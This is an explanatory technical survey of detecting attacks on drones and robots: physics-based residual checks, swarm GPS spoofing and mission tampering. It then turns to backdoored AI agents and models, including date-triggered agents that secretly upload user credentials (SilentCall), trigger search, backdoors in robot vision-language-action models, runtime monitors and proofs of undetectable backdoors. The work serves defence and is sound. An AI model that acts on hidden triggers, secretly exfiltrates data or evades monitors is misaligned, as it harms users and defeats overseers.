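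## Checking drones and robots against physics and against each other

A drone's mass, motors and commands limit where it can be one second from now. An operator can use physics to predict each sensor reading and investigate when the real reading differs too much from the prediction. However, this method only tests whether the machine follows its commands and whether its sensors agree. A drone that flies to a destination chosen by an attacker passes both tests, so the operator also has to compare the flight with the intended mission.

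### From a prediction to an alarm

Physics-based detection repeats the same steps many times a second.

1. Predict the machine's next state, meaning its position, speed and orientation: *x̂*ₖ = *f*(*x*ₖ₋₁, *u*ₖ₋₁). Here *x*ₖ₋₁ is the previous state, *u*ₖ₋₁ the commands sent to the motors and *f* a model of how the machine moves.

2. Subtract the reading that the sensor should give in that state, *h*(*x̂*ₖ), from the reading it actually gives, *z*ₖ. The difference is the residual: *r*ₖ = *z*ₖ − *h*(*x̂*ₖ).

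3. Divide each part of the residual by its normal standard deviation, square the results and add them: *χ*² = Σ (*r*ᵢ / *σ*ᵢ)². If the errors in different readings tend to occur together, the general form *r*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*r* corrects for this, where *S* is the table of their variances and covariances.

4. Add up the scores over a window of several readings, and raise an alarm if the total exceeds a limit. The limit comes from the chi-square distribution, which describes how large such sums get by chance when the errors follow a bell curve.

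Suppose a drone is flying north at 8 metres a second. The model predicts that it will move 8 metres north in one second, but GPS shows it 11 metres north and 1.5 metres east. The residual is 3 metres north and 1.5 metres east. If the standard deviation is 1.5 metres in each direction, the score is (3 / 1.5)² + (1.5 / 1.5)² = 5. The sum of two such squared errors exceeds 9.21 by chance only 1% of the time, so a score of 5 is unremarkable. But if five readings in a row have the same residual, the total is 25, which is above the 1% limit of 23.21 for ten squared errors, so the alarm sounds.

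A 1% limit is far too loose for everyday flying because, with a new window every five seconds, it would cause about seven false alarms an hour. Wind would cause more because the model doesn't include it, so the operator should measure normal residuals in all the weather the drone flies in.

Sudden jumps in a sensor's readings are much easier to detect than slow drift, as *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) points out. An autopilot usually corrects its position estimate a little with every GPS reading, so a false signal that drifts slowly pulls the prediction along with it. If the autopilot moves its estimate by a fifth of each residual and the false signal drifts by 0.1 metres per reading, the residual settles at 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5 metres, a third of a standard deviation.

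Averaging many residuals can still reveal the drift. The formula used for latency gives (2.8 × 1.5 / 0.5)², or about 71 readings, and by then the false position is about 7 metres from the true one. But a steady crosswind could cause the same small, persistent residual.

*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, reports that standard residual detectors catch 35% to 75% of attacks in typical robotic settings, with a false-positive rate of 5%. They catch fewer if the attacker knows part of the model.

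### Early tests on robots and drones

Two early experiments did much better, but in easier conditions. In *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots*, Guo, Kim and colleagues (2017) used a small two-wheeled robot in a 3 by 4 metre space. The robot could locate itself with wheel encoders (which measure how far each wheel has travelled), a laser rangefinder or an indoor positioning system.

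One detector runs several versions of the calculation in parallel. Each version assumes a different sensor is reliable, uses it to estimate the robot's state, and checks the motors and the other sensors against that estimate. The detector then adopts the version that best fits the predicted motion. This can work even when two of the three sensors give false readings, whereas a majority vote could reject the one correct sensor.

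The researchers ran 11 attack scenarios and nine normal runs. The detector identified the affected sensors or motors in every attack, after an average of 0.35 seconds for sensors and 0.61 seconds for motors. Its false-positive rate was 0.86% per check rather than per run, so at ten checks a second it would produce about five false positives a minute.

Guo and colleagues also estimated how large an attack could be without raising an alarm. A false position from the indoor system had to stay within 0.02 metres of the true one, and a change in speed had to stay below 0.006 metres a second, about an eighth of the robot's speed. They concluded that such small errors could do little harm. That is reasonable for this robot, but the indoor system was far more precise than GPS, whose errors are often several metres, so an undetected error outdoors could easily be a hundred times larger.

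Choi, Lee and colleagues extended the idea to drones in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles* (2018). They called the relationships between a vehicle's targets and its movements "control invariants" because they should hold throughout every normal flight. To find these invariants, they started with standard equations for a type of vehicle, such as a quadcopter, and fitted the unknown numbers to recordings of ordinary missions. About five missions were enough for one of their quadcopters.

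During a flight, the fitted model runs alongside the real controller and predicts, for example, how far the drone should be tilting. The detector adds up the squared errors over a window, which was 2.6 seconds long for that quadcopter, then resets the model to the vehicle's measured state. The reset stops small modelling errors from accumulating, but every few seconds it also discards most of the evidence of a slow attack.

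The researchers tested 11 combinations of vehicle and control software, some of them simulated. The detector raised no false alarms in 20 normal missions for each combination and caught every attack, after 0.2 seconds on average. Those 220 missions are few enough that the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.4%. The attacks were also drastic, and several made a vehicle crash. A gentler one, which altered a control setting, took 1.1 seconds to detect.

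A model fitted to a drone running one control program predicted the drone's behaviour poorly under another. Operators therefore need to refit the model after changing the control software, just as they need new baselines after changing a software agent's underlying model.

### Recent flight tests

Newer detectors often learn from examples of attacks instead of starting with a physical model. In *Context-Aware Operational Security for Autonomous Drones*, Tufekci and Tunc (2026) tested one such detector on a home-built drone. They ran each of five scenarios ten times: normal flight, false GPS signals, replayed data, a flood of commands, and false commands sent in mid-flight. The false commands included incorrect waypoints, the positions that make up a drone's route.

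A neural network on the drone's onboard computer assigned each window of 20 control messages to one of the five scenarios. It classified 98.08% of the test windows correctly. Tufekci and Tunc estimated a delay of 225 to 275 milliseconds, mostly the time needed to collect 20 messages.

| Detector | What the researchers tested it on | False positives | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | One wheeled robot, 20 runs | 0.86% of moments | 0.35 s for sensors, 0.61 s for motors |
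| Choi and colleagues | 11 combinations of vehicle and software | None in 220 missions | 0.2 s |
| Tufekci and Tunc | One drone, five scenarios run ten times each | Not given | 0.225–0.275 s (estimated) |

The 98.08% accuracy is hard to interpret without a false-positive rate, and the other scores suggest that the detector missed one class entirely. Precision, the share of windows given a class's label that belong to that class, averaged 96.2% across the five classes, weighted by class size. If the 1.92% of errors had been spread among the classes, precision would have been about 98%. It would fall to 96.2% if the detector never recognised one small class, containing 1.92% of the windows, and gave all of them the label of a much larger class.

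A poorly trained version of the detector scored 80.77%, with the same F1 as a detector that gives every window the same label. This implies about 81% of the test windows belonged to one class, presumably normal flight, and that the class the final detector missed was an attack. Tufekci and Tunc don't publish results for each attack, so the missed class could be the false mid-flight commands, the attack most like tampered instructions.

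The test windows may also have been too similar to the training windows. Neighbouring windows share 15 of their 20 messages, and Tufekci and Tunc don't mention keeping windows from the same flight together when they split the data. Another version got every test window right, and they rejected it because they thought it had memorised its training data. Memorising should not help with new flights, so the perfect score suggests that the test set contained near-copies of the training data.

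*Secure Safety Filter* (2025) describes hardware tests of a drone whose software doesn't rely on any single sensor and is designed to keep the flight safe even when some readings are false.

*Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that, after another detector raises an alarm, identifies which sensors an attacker has targeted. On four real and two simulated vehicles, the method had a detection rate of 96% and a false-positive rate of 5% when attacks affected several sensors.

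Identifying which sensor is giving false readings matters because a drone that ignores all its sensors has nothing to steer by. When Dash and colleagues attacked two of a drone's five sensors, an older recovery method disconnected all five, and the drone climbed to 18 metres instead of 10.

### What accuracies of 97% to 99.99% mean

Some drone intrusion detectors have even higher published accuracies. In *An Efficient Privacy-preserving Intrusion Detection Scheme for UAV Swarm Networks*, Gharami and Moni (2025) trained a neural network on four datasets. Groups of drones could train it together without sharing their raw data.

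| Dataset | Source of the data | Records | Classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAV-IDS | Drone network traffic | 98,736 | 2 | 99.99% |
| UKM-IDS | Network logs | 12,887 | 9 | 99.45% |
| Cyber-Physical | A Tello, a small commercial drone | 33,102 | 3 | 98.05% |
| TLM-UAV | Simulated drone | 12,254 | 5 | 96.85% |

These accuracies are the shares of individual records classified correctly. If a detector classifies ten records a second, an error rate of 0.01% would mean three or four false alarms in an hour of normal flight, and an error rate of 3.15% would mean more than 1,100. Raising an alarm only after several suspicious records in a row would reduce these numbers, but the size of the reduction depends on whether the errors cluster.

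A dataset with many records can also come from only a few flights. Tufekci and Tunc logged about 500,000 messages from only 50 runs. Holding back a fifth of the runs for testing would give ten test runs, two for each scenario. A detector that got all ten right could still be wrong on up to a quarter of new flights.

Splitting the records at random between training and test sets avoids that shortage but makes the test much easier, as it did for Zavrak's detectors. Two records taken a tenth of a second apart on the same flight have nearly the same position, speed and battery level, so a detector can succeed by recognising the flight. Before relying on any of these accuracies, an operator should find out whether the researchers kept all the records from each flight or recording session in the same set.

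Even with a fair split, what a test shows would depend on which attacks the data contains. Network traffic and logs are useful for detecting floods of messages and connections from unknown sources, but much less useful when an attacker edits the work order from which a drone plans its route. The new mission arrives over the usual link, from the usual sender and in the usual format, so a detector trained on traffic has little to find. An accuracy of 99.99% on network traffic is therefore very weak evidence that a detector can recognise tampered instructions.

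### When a drone obeys the wrong mission

Physics-based detectors have the same limitation for a different reason. Guo and colleagues assume that the planner, the program that chooses the robot's route and commands, is trustworthy. In the detector built by Choi and colleagues, the navigation program sends the same targets to the controller and to the model that checks it. If an attacker changes the destination, both receive the wrong target. The drone then tilts, turns and accelerates as the model predicts, so the residuals stay normal while it flies to the wrong place.

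To detect a tampered mission, the operator needs a copy of the original on a machine that the attacker can't alter. Before take-off, they can read the mission back from the drone and compare it with the copy, waypoint by waypoint or by hash. The check takes seconds, but it fails if the drone's software is compromised and returns the original mission while preparing to fly another.

Comparing a drone's position with its planned route during the flight can reveal that an attacker has changed its destination. Suppose the plan is to fly 1,000 metres due north, but an attacker has moved the end point 100 metres to the east. The drone drifts 1 metre off the planned line for every 10 metres it flies north. If the operator allows it to stray 15 metres, the alarm sounds after about 150 metres, or 19 seconds at 8 metres a second. A smaller limit would detect the change sooner but cause more false alarms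 in gusty weather.

A compromised drone can report a false position, so the position used in this comparison should come from outside the drone if possible, for example from radar, a ground camera or planned sightings by other robots.

When an AI model chooses its own route, the operator has no fixed plan to compare the flight with, but can record the limits of the job, such as the permitted area, the maximum height and the approved destinations. An attacker can still redirect the drone within those limits. If it has permission to inspect any of 40 roofs, an attacker can send it to roof 31 instead of roof 12 without breaking a rule. To catch that, the operator has to match each flight to the customer's original order.

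All these checks assume that the operator's copy of the order is correct. If an attacker changed the order before the operator copied it, the drone's order will still match the copy. A second person who confirms the destination with the customer would notice the change. This extra check is worth doing when a wrong destination could be dangerous.

### Comparing drones within a fleet

Drones that fly together are useful baselines for one another because they fly in the same weather. Suppose ten drones inspect a power line on a windy day. Nine land with 28% to 33% of their battery left, and the tenth lands with 15%. On calm days they land with about 40%, so a baseline built in calm weather would flag all ten. Comparing each drone with the median of the others flags only the tenth, which may have malicious code keeping its processor busy or just an old battery.

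Drones can also check one another's positions. Each one reports its satellite position, and radio signals between them measure how far apart they really are. The mismatch for drones *i* and *j* is

| ‖*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ‖ − *d*ᵢⱼ |

where *z*ᵢ and *z*ⱼ are the reported positions, ‖*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ‖ is the distance between them and *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance measured by radio. Suppose two drones report positions 50 metres apart and the radio measures 50.1 metres. The mismatch is 0.1 metres, which is normal. If a false satellite signal moves one reported position 10 metres further away, the mismatch grows to 9.9 metres. With several neighbours, the swarm can work out which drone's position is wrong.

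Comparing the members of a fleet can't reveal tampering that affects them all equally. If a malicious update drains every drone's battery by the same amount, each drone still matches the fleet median. Detecting this also requires a baseline from the fleet's past telemetry, or at least one drone that hasn't received the update.

### When every position shifts together

*Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (Park and Yoo, 2026) analyses the same blind spot for positions from satellite navigation. If false signals add the same shift *c* to every reported position, the difference between two drones' positions is (*z*ᵢ + *c*) − (*z*ⱼ + *c*) = *z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ. The shift cancels out, so a detector that uses only these differences and the distances between drones cannot detect it, however accurate its measurements.

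The remedy is an absolute position reference, which establishes a drone's location without satellites. A fixed radio beacon or a camera that recognises a landmark at a known position can provide one. Park and Yoo simulated attacks in which the whole swarm's reported position shifted at a steady speed, and compared detectors with and without such references.

| Detector | AUROC at 2 cm/s | AUROC at 5 cm/s | AUROC at 20 cm/s |
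|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between drones | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Whether all positions and distances can fit together | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Absolute references alone | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Absolute references combined with distances | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two detectors without references performed close to chance at every speed. The two with references were perfect at 5 centimetres a second and above, but not at 2.

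References have a detection limit because they drift too. A camera's estimate of its position, for example, can slowly move away from the truth. Suppose a reference can drift by up to *γ* centimetres a second. Over a flight of *T* seconds, the alarm limit has to allow for a normal drift of *γT*. In the worst case, the reference drifts in the same direction as the attack and hides another *γT* of it. An attack that begins at time *t*ₛ and moves the swarm at speed *v* produces a total shift of *v*(*T* − *t*ₛ), so the detector raises an alarm only if *v*(*T* − *t*ₛ) is greater than 2*γT*. The slowest detectable attack is therefore

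*v* = 2*γ* / (1 − *t*ₛ/*T*)

In the simulations, the attack began a quarter of the way through the flight, which makes the limit 2.67*γ*. Park and Yoo measured 2.66*γ* plus 1.3 centimetres a second, and they attribute the additional 1.3 centimetres a second to noise in the reference. With a reference that drifts by 1 centimetre a second, the limit is about 4 centimetres a second. A shift at that speed would move the swarm about 2.4 metres in the remaining 60 seconds of an 80-second flight. Using a fixed beacon as the reference would remove the drift and lower the limit to 1.3 centimetres a second.

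Detecting a common shift takes one reference, detecting a rotation of the whole swarm takes two, and recovering every drone's true position takes three that are not in a straight line. If *f* references may be compromised, recovery requires at least 2*f* + 1 or *f* + 3 references, whichever is larger, so it takes four references to tolerate one compromised reference and five to tolerate two.

The system can locate a drone that has no reference by using its radio-measured distances to drones that have one. In 20 simulated flights of eight drones, false signals moved the swarm by about 10 metres without setting off the autopilots' built-in alarms. Four of the drones had references, and the system located the other four with a median error of 0.39 metres. In another test, the error was 0.31 metres when a quarter of the references were compromised and 2.27 metres when half were.

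Using references of the same kind is risky because they can all fail in the same way. In one of Park and Yoo's simulations, shared errors cut the detection rate from 100% to 17%. Combining cameras and beacons would be safer than using cameras alone.

A swarm without references can still detect some attacks. Park and Yoo also tested a monitor that analyses the differences between each drone's satellite readings and its own motion estimate. It detected all 20 attacked flights at every speed they tried, from 2 to 20 centimetres a second. It raised one false alarm in ten normal flights, which are too few to give a useful estimate of the false alarm rate. The monitor also couldn't determine the swarm's true position, so the drones couldn't have used it to navigate home.

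All of these results come from simulations, with no real drones or radio signals. A real attacker would also find it hard to shift a large swarm evenly, because a single transmitter can do so exactly for at most nine drones, and larger swarms require several coordinated transmitters. The attack is therefore a greater concern for small swarms.

### Test tasks and trust scores

Position checks don't detect a drone that reports its location accurately but performs its tasks poorly. In *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose giving each drone a trust score based on how it carries out tasks. The swarm's manager mixes short test tasks, such as flying quickly to a chosen point, with real ones. It then measures how long the drone took and how far from the point it arrived.

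The manager sets the destination of a test task, so it has its own record of where the drone should be. The task can therefore expose a drone that substitutes another destination, even if the drone flies there perfectly.

The manager updates its estimate after every task using Bayes' rule, which combines an earlier probability with new evidence. Suppose 5% of drones are compromised. A compromised drone fails 60% of test tasks, and an untampered one fails 10% because of wind and other ordinary problems. After one failure, the probability that the drone is compromised is

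(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 24%

A second failure raises it to 65% and a third to 92%, if the failures are independent. But a worn battery alone could make an uncompromised drone fail all three tests, so the manager should repeat them at different times and compare the results with those of similar drones.

Wang and colleagues suggest admitting drones with high scores, rejecting those with low scores and referring uncertain cases to the drone's neighbours. Each neighbour keeps its own score for the drone, based on their past dealings. Good behaviour raises the score gradually, older evidence counts for less, and bad behaviour brings an extra penalty. The manager combines the neighbours' scores, which limits the effect of one mistaken observation. As with co-observation, compromised neighbours could still give false reports.

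The scheme depends heavily on how compromised drones behave in the tests. Wang and colleagues expect them to save energy for a later attack and so arrive late or off target. Some may, but a hijacked drone could also do every test task well and misbehave only on real ones. The tests would also miss a dormant backdoor unless one of them happened to include the trigger.

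## Looking for backdoors that act only on a trigger

A backdoored agent does the same work as an untouched one until its trigger appears, so its telemetry shows no anomalies before then. The backdoor can take years to show up in everyday work. An operator can search the model for it in advance or try to detect it when it acts.

### How long it takes to meet a trigger

Suppose a trigger appears in one input in 10,000. The chance that *n* runs in a row all miss it is 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when

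*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000

If a trigger appears in one of every 10,000 ordinary runs, an operator needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An agent that handles 20 invoices a day would take just over four years to complete that many. For any rare trigger, the number of runs needed is about 3 divided by the trigger's frequency. If the operator's detector catches only 60% of triggered runs, a 95% chance of an alarm requires about 50,000 runs.

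This calculation assumes the trigger appears at random and at a steady rate. An attacker who controls the trigger can keep it out of every invoice until the day of the theft, so years of clean runs are weak evidence that the next one will be clean.

If a backdoor is triggered by a date, ordinary runs collected before that date won't reveal it, however many there are. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues built language models that produced harmful text when the prompt gave a certain year, and safety training did not remove the behaviour. A model usually learns the date from its prompt, so testers who think to check for a date trigger can put a future date there, give the agent harmless tasks on an isolated machine and watch what it does.

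### Detecting a hidden tool call

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a date-triggered backdoor in agents that run commands on a user's computer, then tested four ways of detecting it. The agents used two sizes of the Qwen3 language model. When the prompt gave the year as 2026, the agents completed the requested task but also uploaded the user's credentials to an outside address.

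The backdoored agents made the malicious call in at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and none of their replies mentioned it. The call usually accompanied a legitimate one, so the trace of a triggered run usually contained one extra tool call. Without the trigger, the agents chose the right tool call 88% to 90% of the time, about as often as clean models trained on the same conversations.

Five of the six backdoored agents also made the malicious call in 0.2% to 0.6% of requests without the trigger. The sixth made none in 1,000 such requests. At a rate of 0.3%, about 1,000 ordinary requests give a 95% chance of at least one malicious call, so an operator who checks every call could discover the backdoor before its trigger date. Across a larger set of training runs, 25 of the 63 models with a working backdoor made the call in more than 2% of requests without the trigger.

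The four detection methods differ mainly in the access they require.

| Method | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Checking tool calls as the agent makes them | The calls and the conversation | Caught every malicious call, with a false-positive rate of 1.73% |
| Sampling at high temperature | The model's weights and a way to recognise a malicious call | Exposed the call in about 2% to 4% of untriggered prompts, and never in the clean models |
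| Comparing weights | The original model and the training recipe | Backdoored models had changed 1.5 to 2.2 times as much as clean ones |
| Alignment benchmarks | The benchmarks and a matching clean model | Did not separate backdoored models from clean ones |

The runtime check has two stages. A small classifier reads each call before it runs and rates it safe, warning or critical. If the rating is critical, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the call. On 10,007 commands, the classifier alone caught every malicious call but also flagged 16.35% of the legitimate ones. Adding the judge reduced that to 1.73% and took about half a second per call on average. The judge has to be a sufficiently capable model, because a smaller one approved two malicious calls that the classifier had flagged.

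The 1.73% false alarm rate is per call, so if errors are independent, about 16% of normal ten-call runs would raise at least one false alarm.

The perfect detection rate is limited evidence because every malicious call was the same command, placed in different conversations. The upload address also contained "exfil", short for exfiltration, which may have made the command easier to recognise. Pallakonda and colleagues acknowledge that detecting a variety of malicious calls is a separate question. However, the classifier had not simply memorised the command, because its training data did not include it.

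Testers can sample from a model at a high temperature to try to make a backdoor act without its trigger. A language model picks each token from a range of possible tokens, and the temperature setting controls how often it picks unlikely ones. At a temperature of 2.0, much higher than in normal use, the backdoored models produced the malicious call in 2.1% to 4.1% of untriggered prompts. The clean models never produced it in 12,000 attempts at high temperatures. At a rate of 2.1%, about 150 prompts give a 95% chance of seeing the call at least once, compared with 30,000 runs for the rare trigger in the earlier example.

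The researchers recognised the call by searching for a string they already knew. A real defender would need something like the runtime classifier instead. If it wrongly flagged 1% or 2% of ordinary calls, it would raise about as many false alarms as real ones, and someone would have to read every flagged call.

The researchers measured how far the distribution of weights in each part of a model had shifted from the original model's. The largest shift was 0.0067 in the smaller backdoored model and 0.0030 in its clean counterpart, compared with 0.0410 and 0.0280 in the larger pair. The larger clean model had shifted about four times as far as the smaller backdoored one, so an auditor can't use one limit for every model. The auditor has to train a clean model for comparison using the same recipe, which the publisher may have misreported. The study used only one clean model of each size, so it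 is unclear how much two clean models of the same size would differ.

Alignment benchmarks failed to detect the backdoors because their prompts didn't contain the trigger. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the larger backdoored model scored within 0.3 points of the clean one. On XSTest, another benchmark, the backdoored models scored higher than the clean ones.

These results are good evidence that a backdoor can be visible in an agent's tool calls even when the agent's replies and benchmark scores don't reveal it. But they all come from one malicious command, one trigger and one family of models, so they can't show how often a monitor would catch a less blatant command.

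### Token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each token it might write next. A triggered backdoor can make the model unusually confident in the attacker's chosen words, and several chatbot defences look for this. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same sign reveals backdoors in agents that answer questions, write code, use websites and drive in a simulation. The seven attacks in the study planted triggers in the agents' plans, memories or tool results.

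The attacker's tokens had slightly higher probabilities on average, but the difference varied between tasks. A detector that compared these probabilities with a reference model's did only modestly better than guessing. Feng and colleagues suggest that an agent's later steps mix the attacker's influence with ordinary reasoning and tool output, which weakens the signal. The method also needs token probabilities, which an operator may not be able to get from a model provider.

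Performance was no more reliable as a sign. One coding agent carried out the attacker's action in 88% of triggered runs, yet its accuracy fell only from 78% to 76%. Under the same attack, a question-answering agent's accuracy fell much further, from 71% to 56%. (The paper's text gives the second agent's accuracy as 74%, but its table lists that figure under a different attack.)

Token counts may be more useful for detecting attacks through memory, which used the most tokens because the agent kept retrieving the poisoned notes and adding them to its prompt. Attacks on the agent's plans added few tokens, so a normal count doesn't rule out a backdoor.

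### Searching for the trigger

An operator who knew the trigger could block it and search stored prompts for earlier attacks. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to test how well defenders can find the trigger. The defender has the model's weights and knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison.

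The simplest method was the most successful. The researchers took about 24,000 tokens, added each one to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Methods that used the model's gradients to improve a string step by step never found the trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that overcome a model's safeguards whether or not it has a backdoor.

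This test was easier than a defender's task would be in practice, because the researchers included the trigger among the candidates and inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. Even so, testing one model takes about 3.6 million answers. Testing every pair of those tokens would take about 86 billion, so the method is impractical for trigger phrases.

A high rank can also be misleading. In one model that labelled messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label, so the trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. In another model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model so easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself, but poor safety training could make a model just as fragile.

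They separated triggers from jailbreaks more successfully by measuring how much each token weakened the link between the prompt and the weights behind the model's normal behaviour. Most of the jailbreaks weakened it less than the triggers did. The paper gives a cutoff of 0.70 in its method but 0.80 in its results, so the filter needs testing on new models with a cutoff fixed in advance.

Triggers based on meaning are harder to list but may be easier to find by accident. One model learned to misbehave when it saw phrases about Joe Biden. It also misbehaved on up to 97% of prompts that mentioned Donald Trump or Barack Obama, although neither name was a planted trigger. A tester who tried prompts about various politicians would have noticed something wrong without guessing the exact trigger.

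Hughes and colleagues also found changes of up to 10 points in TruthfulQA scores, whereas Pallakonda and colleagues found almost none. This may be because many of the backdoors in ToxScreen altered a model's opinions or its willingness to refuse, while SilentCall's added one command. Scores also rose for some backdoors and fell for others, and an operator without a matching clean model wouldn't know what score to expect. TruthfulQA is therefore a poor general test for backdoors.

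### Backdoors in robots

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Researchers have planted several kinds of backdoor in them. In tests of BadVLA, a white patch in the image made the robot fail its task. GoBA uses a physical object to redirect the robot to the attacker's goal. DropVLA makes the robot open its gripper when a red dot appears in the image and the instruction contains a certain word. INFUSE puts the backdoor in parts of the model that later training changes little, so the backdoor can survive when a buyer adapts the model with clean data.

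Several defences work while the robot is running. *When Attention Betrays* (2026) describes one that locates a possible trigger by comparing the model's internal representation of each part of an image with a reference distribution. In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead monitor the model's uncertainty about each part of the image. This uncertainty varies across the scene in normal runs, but the triggers they studied made it almost uniform.

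In simulation, TrustVLA caught 1,989 of 2,000 runs with a BadVLA trigger and all 2,000 with an INFUSE trigger. It raised no false alarms in 2,000 normal runs for each attack. After an alarm, it looks for a small region that returns the score to normal when covered, then fills that region in so the robot can continue. On a real robot arm, a BadVLA trigger cut successful runs on one task from 28 to 1 out of 30, and TrustVLA raised them to 24. On another task, successful runs fell from 17 to 1, and TrustVLA raised them to 15.

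*TMT* (2026) introduces another detector and compares it with ten others, including TrustVLA, on familiar tasks, where the detectors had normal runs to learn from, and on unfamiliar ones. The table includes RND, a general anomaly detector, because it used only data on the robot's state, which is the closest input to ordinary telemetry. Each cell gives the detection rate followed by the false-positive rate.

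| Detector | Tasks | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMT | Familiar | 100% / 1.6% | 95% / 0.6% | 100% / 1.3% |
| TMT | Unfamiliar | 100% / 0.6% | 83% / 8.6% | 74% / 0% |
| TrustVLA | Familiar | 100% / 0.2% | 19% / 22% | 10% / 22% |
| TrustVLA | Unfamiliar | 100% / 0.6% | 18% / 51% | 0.4% / 0.4% |
| RND | Familiar | 99% / 3.4% | 86% / 3.4% | 60% / 4.4% |
| RND | Unfamiliar | 1% / 8.6% | 0.6% / 37% | 17% / 30% |

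TrustVLA worked very well against BadVLA but was almost useless against DropVLA and GoBA. TrustVLA excludes triggers that aren't visual, and DropVLA's trigger is partly a word. But it includes physical objects, which GoBA uses as triggers, so that failure counts against the method. The TMT researchers adapted the other detectors themselves, which may have put some of those detectors at a disadvantage.

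Using only the robot's state, RND caught most triggered runs on familiar tasks, which is encouraging for an operator whose robot repeats the same jobs. It failed on unfamiliar tasks, as a detector will if it can't distinguish a new job from a wrong one.

TMT's results on unfamiliar tasks also depend on triggered runs that a new operator wouldn't have. One part of the detector compares the tokens entering the model with those from normal runs. The other predicts how a chosen layer will change those tokens and measures the error. The researchers chose that layer using triggered runs that TMT had already detected on familiar tasks. An operator without such runs would have to rely on the token comparison, which by itself detected only 15% of DropVLA runs on unfamiliar tasks.

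On a real robot arm, TMT and RND both caught every GoBA run on two unfamiliar tasks without a false alarm. The researchers ran each task only 30 times, too few to rule out a false-positive rate of several per cent. On unfamiliar tasks, TMT's alarm for DropVLA came on average 5.7 decisions after the trigger appeared, by which time the robot may already have dropped what it was holding.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

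*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proved that no efficient test can detect certain backdoors if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes to it, such as altering the last digits of the loan amount.

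Their most general result concerns an inspector who can query the model but can't see its weights. The backdoored model checks each input for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers. This works for any classifier, if secure digital signatures exist. An ordinary input is very unlikely to contain a valid signature by chance, so 30,000 runs almost certainly wouldn't include one that triggers the backdoor. Having examples of earlier triggered inputs wouldn't help an inspector create a new one.

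A stronger result holds even when the inspector also has the weights and training data. The company follows the agreed training procedure but secretly chooses the random numbers that go into it. To distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one, the inspector would have to solve a problem that the proof assumes no efficient algorithm can solve. For random Fourier features, one type of model, the problem is continuous learning with errors, which involves finding a hidden pattern in noisy data. For networks with a single hidden layer of random weights, it is sparse principal component analysis, which involves finding a faint signal that affects only a few of many variables.

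Standard numerical software is enough to build the first type, and *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) presents a working version written with it.

However, these models are far simpler than the ones that run agents. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the stronger result needs a single-layer network whose weights come from a known random distribution, which pre-trained models don't have. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the theory to some deep networks. Their backdoored and honest models are so similar that even a detector with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. But their result requires that the first layer be random and fixed, and that the later layers not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. They also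 note that other researchers' extension to language models is too inefficient for practical use.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) applies related ideas to modern image networks and transformers, the type of network behind language models. But it deals with classifiers, while an agent's model produces long sequences of actions.

Poisoning the training data is the best-known way to plant a backdoor in a language model, but Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this method can't provide the same protection. If an attacker uses only labelled examples to teach a model to recognise triggers, a defender with the model's weights and equally many labelled examples could learn the rule by running the same training procedure. The attacker therefore can't teach a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

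The defender still has to get the examples, which for a backdoor like SilentCall's could mean about a thousand prompts, each labelled by whether it contains the trigger. An operator who has never seen the backdoor act has no triggered prompts to label, so Kaneko's result is more useful after an attack than before one.

### Catching the backdoor when it acts

The undetectability proofs concern an inspector who has no triggered input and wants to know whether a model contains a backdoor. An operator monitoring a working agent, by contrast, receives the triggered input when the attacker uses the backdoor, and the agent must then act differently for the attack to succeed. SilentCall's agents had to send the stolen credentials somewhere, and the runtime monitor flagged the command without knowing the trigger or examining the weights. No result by Goldwasser and colleagues rules out this kind of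 detection.

The proofs also don't guarantee that a monitor will succeed. A fraudulent loan approval looks like any other approval, so a monitor that examined only the agent's steps and timings would have little chance of catching it. The bank has to check the applicant's finances independently, just as an invoice agent's operator has to check bills against purchase orders.

Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse a defence that doesn't require detecting the backdoor. The operator adds random noise to copies of each input, which can destroy a small hidden signal, and combines the model's answers. The operator needs to know how much an attacker might alter the input, because too little noise leaves the backdoor working and too much makes the model useless. The method suits numerical inputs such as images better than an agent's instructions, where changing a few characters can change the task.

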